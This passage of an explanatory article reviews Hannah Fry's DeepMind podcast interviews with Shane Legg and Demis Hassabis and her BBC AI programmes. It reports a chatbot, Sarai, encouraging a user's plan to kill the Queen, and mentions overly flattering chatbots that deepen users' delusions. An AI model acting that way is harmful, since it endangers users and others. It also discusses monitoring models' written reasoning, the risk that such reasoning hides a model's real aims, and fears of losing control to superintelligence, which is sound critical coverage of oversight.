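Fry's programme also did not neglect these subjects compared with its independent rivals. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, earlier in 2024, they spent about eleven and a half minutes on governance, open source and security. Fry and Hassabis spent about eight and a half on openness, containment and regulation. Patel went into more specialised problems, such as how to stop rogue states from stealing a model, but his audience already follows the field, unlike most of Fry's.

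### A tour of the products

In July 2025, unusually for the programme, Fry spent half an hour trying out Google's AI tools in *A Whistle Stop Tour of AI Creation with Paige Bailey*. Bailey led the company's developer relations, the work of getting programmers to use its products. She showed Fry how to write prompts and how to "vibe code", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting the AI write it. Fry also made her own version of a well-known internet joke, an AI-generated video of someone eating spaghetti.

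The company called this "a slight departure from our usual deep dives", but it had precedents. In late 2024 Fry had tried the languages of Project Astra, a prototype assistant, and the notes to an episode on NotebookLM, Google's research tool, included a link for listeners to use it.

In an episode like this, Fry stands in for the customer. A demonstration can show a beginner what a tool is for, and it is a limited test because the tool can fail in front of the audience. But a few tasks chosen by an enthusiast for the product can't show how often it fails, which was the first thing Fry wanted to know about courtroom software. The company linked to five Google products below the episode, under the words "try the tools yourself".

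## The Legg and Hassabis interviews of December 2025, and Fry's work in 2026

The podcast ended 2025 with interviews with two of DeepMind's three founders, released five days apart. The first was with Shane Legg, now the company's chief AGI scientist, in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). Fry asked whether current systems showed "little sparks" of AGI. Legg said they showed a lot more than sparks, but that their abilities were uneven. He said models can use about 150 languages but don't pick up new skills over time as a new employee would, and are unreliable at reasoning about pictures. Asked which of two cars is bigger, a model may choose the one that looks bigger without accounting for the other being further away.

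### Rival definitions of AGI

Legg's scale has three levels. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds have managed, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Artificial superintelligence goes far beyond full AGI. Legg admitted that every definition of superintelligence he had tried had serious problems.

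Fry put some competing definitions of AGI to Legg. One was a good score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions across academic subjects. Another was the ability to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a third was turning $100,000 into $1 million. Legg thought the money test was too narrow, because a trading program might pass it and be able to do nothing else. He also objected to any fixed set of tasks, because a system could pass them all and still fail at something almost anyone can do. He didn't address the kitchen test, and Fry didn't return to it. That test is awkward for his own definition, because most people can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen but it is hard to say how much of that ability is cognitive.

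Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The system would first attempt thousands of tasks with known typical human performance, and a single failure would rule it out. A team would then have a month or two to find any other cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't, and could look inside the system to do so. If the team found none, Legg would call the system AGI for most practical purposes.

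This is a strict test of a fairly modest ability. Legg pointed out that the typical person isn't going to be Mozart or Einstein, so minimal AGI "doesn't necessarily revolutionize the world". He added that people who disagree with him about dates are often just using a different definition of AGI. Fry's questions were useful because a listener who heard only his forecast could easily have thought he was predicting something much grander.

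### Driverless cars and the healthy patient

Legg hopes to make AI ethical by having it reason. He calls this "system two safety", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A model could use that step to work out the likely consequences of each action and compare them with a set of norms, and people could check its reasoning. Legg thinks such a system could in principle become more ethical than people, because it would apply its principles more consistently.

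Fry asked what would happen before the reasoning was that good. She said that saving as many lives as possible works quite well as a rule for driverless cars, but that in medicine "you can't sacrifice" one healthy patient to save five others. She asked how DeepMind would make sure that a system reasoned in the right direction.

Legg replied that nobody can guarantee everything, and that a surgeon who promises a 100% safe operation isn't telling the truth. Developers have to test their systems, monitor them in use and withdraw them if they fail too often. That is sensible, but Fry was describing a system that carries out a bad plan perfectly, which is a different problem from a good surgical plan going wrong. Tests can catch a bad plan only if somebody has already decided which principle applies where. In 2018 Fry had argued that such choices lie outside the algorithm, but she didn't say so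 to Legg.

Legg himself raised an important weakness in his proposal, which is that somebody has to check that the written reasoning reflects what the system is really trying to do. Fry then asked about limits on release. When Legg mentioned tests in "risky areas", she asked "Like what?" and he named bioweapons and hacking. He said the company might not release a model that got a bad result, and Fry did not ask whether that had ever happened.

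### The 80 engineers

Legg expects AI to go far beyond human intelligence because of the brain's physical limits. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre could use 200 megawatts, 10 million times as much. Signals travel at about 30 metres a second in the brain and at the speed of light in a data centre, which is also about 10 million times faster. The brain's channels run at about 100 hertz, and a machine's can run at 10 billion hertz. These figures are a good reason to doubt that the brain is the best possible thinking machine, but they don't show that anybody knows how to use the extra capacity. The power comparison also shows how much the brain does with very little power.

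Fry asked whether this would mean "massive inequality", with those who had nothing left to offer the economy "completely left behind". Legg said it would mean a massive transformation, in which the system of exchanging labour for access to resources might stop working. He said there would be far more wealth, and society needed to think about how to distribute it. He had told the heads of leading British universities that every department should be studying what AGI meant for its subject.

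Fry, who had once presented a BBC film on pandemics, asked Legg if he felt like the experts of March 2020, who were warning about an exponential curve while everyone else was still in the pub. The comparison was generous to Legg, because those experts turned out to be right. He answered more cautiously, saying that it did feel a bit like that, but that most predictions of enormous change come to nothing.

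She then asked him to describe the next few years. Legg said that a job that used to need 100 software engineers might need 20 with advanced AI tools. Fry later brought up "those 80 software engineers who are no longer needed" and the graduates who were already noticing the effects, and asked if any industries would escape. Legg thought plumbers were safe for a while, as were people whose personality is part of what they sell, such as influencers. He said anybody who can do their whole job over the internet with a laptop should expect competition from AI.

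"That leaves a lot of people though, doesn't it?" Fry said. Legg answered that people who study the different parts of society needed to take AGI seriously, and that many of them didn't. He added that the public often understood AI better than experts, who like to think their own field is too deep for it. Fry then said, "I think I want to end with your now quite famous prediction".

Fry had asked three times about the people who lose out, which is more persistence than she usually shows on this podcast, but never got an answer about what would happen to them. Legg may not have one, and he was honest to say that the problem needs more work. But Fry could have asked him questions that were easier to answer, such as where the figure of 20 came from, since cheaper software might lead customers to want more of it, or whether Google expected to keep only a fifth of its own engineers.

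Google DeepMind has since taken up some of Legg's call for more study, so one of the companies causing the disruption now runs some of the research on it. It launched the DeepMind Institute in September 2026. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) says the institute will study what comes after AGI, from safety to "giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth".

### Legg's forecasts

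Legg confirmed his famous prediction of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and referred listeners to his blog from 2009. Earlier in the interview he had guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away, but said it could be one or five. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, and within a decade. Fry told him he had been "incredibly consistent", and in her closing remarks she told listeners he'd "had a habit of being right in the past".

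Fry gave no examples. His best-known forecast could not yet serve as one, because 2028 was more than two years away. In 2022, he had also given the podcast the same odds of AGI by a slightly later date, around 2030. The difference is small, but she was recommending his timelines to her audience because of his record, and she could have said which predictions it included.

### Hassabis on the race and the product

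Fry opened the second interview, Google DeepMind's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis* (2025), by recalling that in their first conversation Hassabis had talked about "root node" problems, whose solutions make many other advances possible. She told him "you've made pretty good on your promise, I have to say". AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, justifies some of that praise. Hassabis's other examples were still hopes or work in progress: a room-temperature superconductor, better batteries, and a partnership with the fusion company Commonwealth Fusion Systems.

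Fry reminded Hassabis of his recent remark that, given his way, he would have "left AI in the lab for longer" and perhaps cured cancer, and asked if something had been lost. He said they had "lost and gained something". The slower route, he said, would have been purer science, with more care at each step. The success of chatbots had brought in money and let the public try AI for themselves, but it had also created a "pretty crazy race condition" that made rigorous science harder. "I think we're getting that balance right," he said of his own company. Fry then asked how Gemini 3, Google's newest model, had managed to lead on so many benchmarks when people had expected progress to slow, rather than asking what care the company had given up.

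She was better on the model's faults. She called Gemini 3 "exceptional", but said that by one metric it still gave answers when it should decline, and asked why it couldn't attach a confidence score to them as AlphaFold does. Hassabis agreed that it needed to. Fry then suggested that the model must already calculate probabilities. He said it does, but only for the next token, the small piece of text it is about to produce. A model can give each next word in a sentence a high probability and still get the fact wrong. Hassabis thought models would have to review their output and assess each statement as a whole. Fry's follow-up question led to a short explanation of hallucination that is better than most.

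Fry got a similar admission from Hassabis about Genie, which generates virtual worlds that a user or another AI can explore. She asked how the company knew the physics was right and didn't just look plausible. He said the physics was only approximate for now, and not accurate enough to rely on for robotics. His team was building a benchmark out of simple experiments, such as balls rolling down tracks.

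Fry asked what would happen if there was an AI bubble and it burst. Hassabis repeated his view from 2024 that AI was overhyped in the short term and underrated in the longer term. He thought some start-ups were probably in a bubble. He said his job was to make sure that Google came out strong either way, which its own chips and profitable products would help it do, and Fry didn't ask how a burst bubble would affect anyone else.

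She also raised the danger of people talking to chatbots so much that they end up "spiralling into self radicalising", and asked how to avoid "echo chambers of one". Hassabis said the industry had seen the harm that overly flattering systems could do. He said Google had given Gemini 3 a warm but "scientific personality" that would push back if a user said the earth was flat, but he gave no figures on how often it did. Fry then asked what was closest to his vision of AGI.

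The weakest exchange came when Fry asked whether it would take an incident to make governments cooperate. Hassabis hoped not. "Most of the main labs are pretty responsible," he said, and commercial pressure helped, because a business renting an AI agent will want to know the agent's limits and will avoid "cowboy" operators. If something did go wrong, he hoped it would be "medium-sized" and serve as a warning.

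The commercial argument has some merit, but customers mostly care about harm to themselves and have much less reason to pay for protection against a biological attack on somebody else. Half an hour earlier, Hassabis had said that the commercial race made careful work harder, and he would soon call it probably the most ferocious capitalist competition ever. Fry did not challenge his answer and asked if there was anything humans could do that machines never would.

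She pressed him hardest on that subject, and did it well, though it isn't something for which Google can be held to account. When Hassabis said that nobody had found anything in the universe that a computer couldn't in principle compute, she added "So far", and he agreed. She then asked if he really meant everything, including the warmth of the studio lights and the feel of the desk under their hands, and he said he did.

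By the four tests of challenge, the interviews come out much alike.

| Test | Legg | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| Raises a problem | Yes: moral reasoning, inequality, jobs | Yes: hallucinations, a bubble, radicalised users |
| Brings contrary evidence or the guest's own words | Yes: rival definitions, his own 80 engineers | Yes: his remark about the lab, a metric on Gemini 3 |
| Presses after the first answer | Yes on jobs, but without getting an answer | Yes on hallucinations and computability; no on the race or the labs' responsibility |
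| Questions the company's conduct | Barely: asks how it limits releases | Partly: asks what the faster route had cost |

Hassabis also told Fry that his company expected AGI in five to ten years, which he thought was very little time to build the institutions to handle it. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he has since shortened that estimate to two to three years.

### Weapons and late safety reports

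Two decisions that Google made in 2025 would have given Fry something more concrete to ask about. In February the company removed from its AI principles a 2018 list of uses it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Hassabis defended the new principles in a company blog post written with James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

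That was a large change for Hassabis, who had told Fry in 2019 that DeepMind had ruled out military and surveillance work. In December, Fry told him she had gone back to the transcript of that interview, but the passage she quoted was about a theory of the evolution of consciousness.

The other decision was to release Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limitations. Google published a short one about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking promises about openness it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google had called the March version experimental. It told *Time* magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute,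 had checked the model.

The complaint was mainly about when the public could read the results, but Google's reply was about whether the tests took place. Legg would have been a good person to ask, since he had just told Fry about the tests his company runs before a release.

A 50-minute interview cannot cover everything, and most listeners would probably rather hear about the future of work than the date of a model card. Omitting the weapons pledge is harder to excuse. The change to the pledge was major news and contradicted something the guest had said on the same programme, and he had personally defended it.

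### The podcast in 2026

Google DeepMind's episode notes (2026) list nine new episodes between 10 March and 24 November. The first marked ten years since AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Fry's guests were Thore Graepel, who had worked on AlphaGo, and Pushmeet Kohli, who runs the company's science programme. In December Hassabis had called cracking Go "bittersweet", because the game had been a "beautiful mystery". Lee, who retired three years after the match, could have discussed this from experience, but he wasn't a guest.

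Two summer episodes dealt directly with safety. In June Fry discussed what happens when millions of AI agents meet. The episode spent nearly seven minutes on security and traps set for agents, and about three on "cognitive monoculture", the risk that systems that think alike will all make the same mistake. In July she spoke to Neel Nanda, who leads a team in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. They spent ten minutes on monitoring a model's written reasoning, the method Legg favours, and almost 14 on auditing models for safety, far more time than Fry and Hassabis gave to containment in 2024. The episode notes list the "inherent limits" of the monitoring method as a topic.

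In August Fry devoted an episode to the problem she had raised about Gemini 3. Her guest was Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at the company, who has worked on the mathematics of uncertainty for 30 years. Other episodes covered weather forecasting, watermarks for AI-generated material, the human genome and the brain. Several came with links to the company's latest systems.

On 19 November Fry interviewed Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and "why real-world products are essential to building AGI". A year earlier Hassabis had told her he would have preferred to keep AI in the lab for longer, so the company had become much more confident in arguing for releasing products.

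All the guests named in the notes work for Google DeepMind. In November the company was still promising "No hype. No spin" in the podcast's description.

### Fry's television programmes

Fry's work for the BBC that year had a very different tone. *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry*, a three-part series made by the BBC and the Open University, began on BBC Two on 23 February. World Screen's *Hannah Fry Investigates AI Stories in New BBC Two Series* said she would meet people who had fallen in love with chatbots and people "whose lives have been upended by Silicon Valley corporations". The Open University's *AI Confidential* said the series would cover both the harm AI can do and its "extraordinary potential".

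The first episode was about Jaswant Singh Chail, a teenager who began a relationship with a chatbot called Sarai in 2021. They exchanged 5,000 messages in three weeks, according to TV Guide's *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry*. With Sarai's encouragement, he broke into Windsor Castle on Christmas Day with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. This is an example of the "echo chamber of one" that Fry had described to Hassabis two months before the broadcast. One extreme case can't show how common the problem is, but it makes an answer about flat-earthers seem inadequate.

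Asked about romance with chatbots in BBC Science Focus' *'I don’t think it’s that weird'*, Fry said "I wouldn't do it, but I don't think it's that weird", and described a spectrum of cases. The reviewer in The Irish Times' *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry* (2026) found the first episode "absorbing" and took a darker message from it, that AI is more likely to steal our souls than our jobs.

The second episode covered two cases involving driverless cars, including the first death of a pedestrian, and the question of who should be held responsible, according to Episode Calendar's *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry*. The podcast had covered driverless cars in 2025 with Waymo, Google's sister company. Engineers can explain how a car detects the road, but it is strange to leave the manufacturer to answer who is to blame when the car kills somebody, and Fry didn't have to do that on the BBC.

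BBC Two also showed *The Future with Hannah Fry*, a series on science and technology that also covers rewilding. An October episode was about machine learning. The Irish Times' *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026) described Fry as on "much firmer ground" there than on *Celebrity Traitors*. Its headline raised the episode's central worry, asking whether AI might one day treat people as people have treated gorillas in zoos. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas depend on human goodwill for their survival because humans are cleverer, and people could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. When Legg told Fry on the podcast that superintelligence was coming and that competition might make it impossible to stop, she asked him about inequality, and neither of them discussed whether people would still be in charge.
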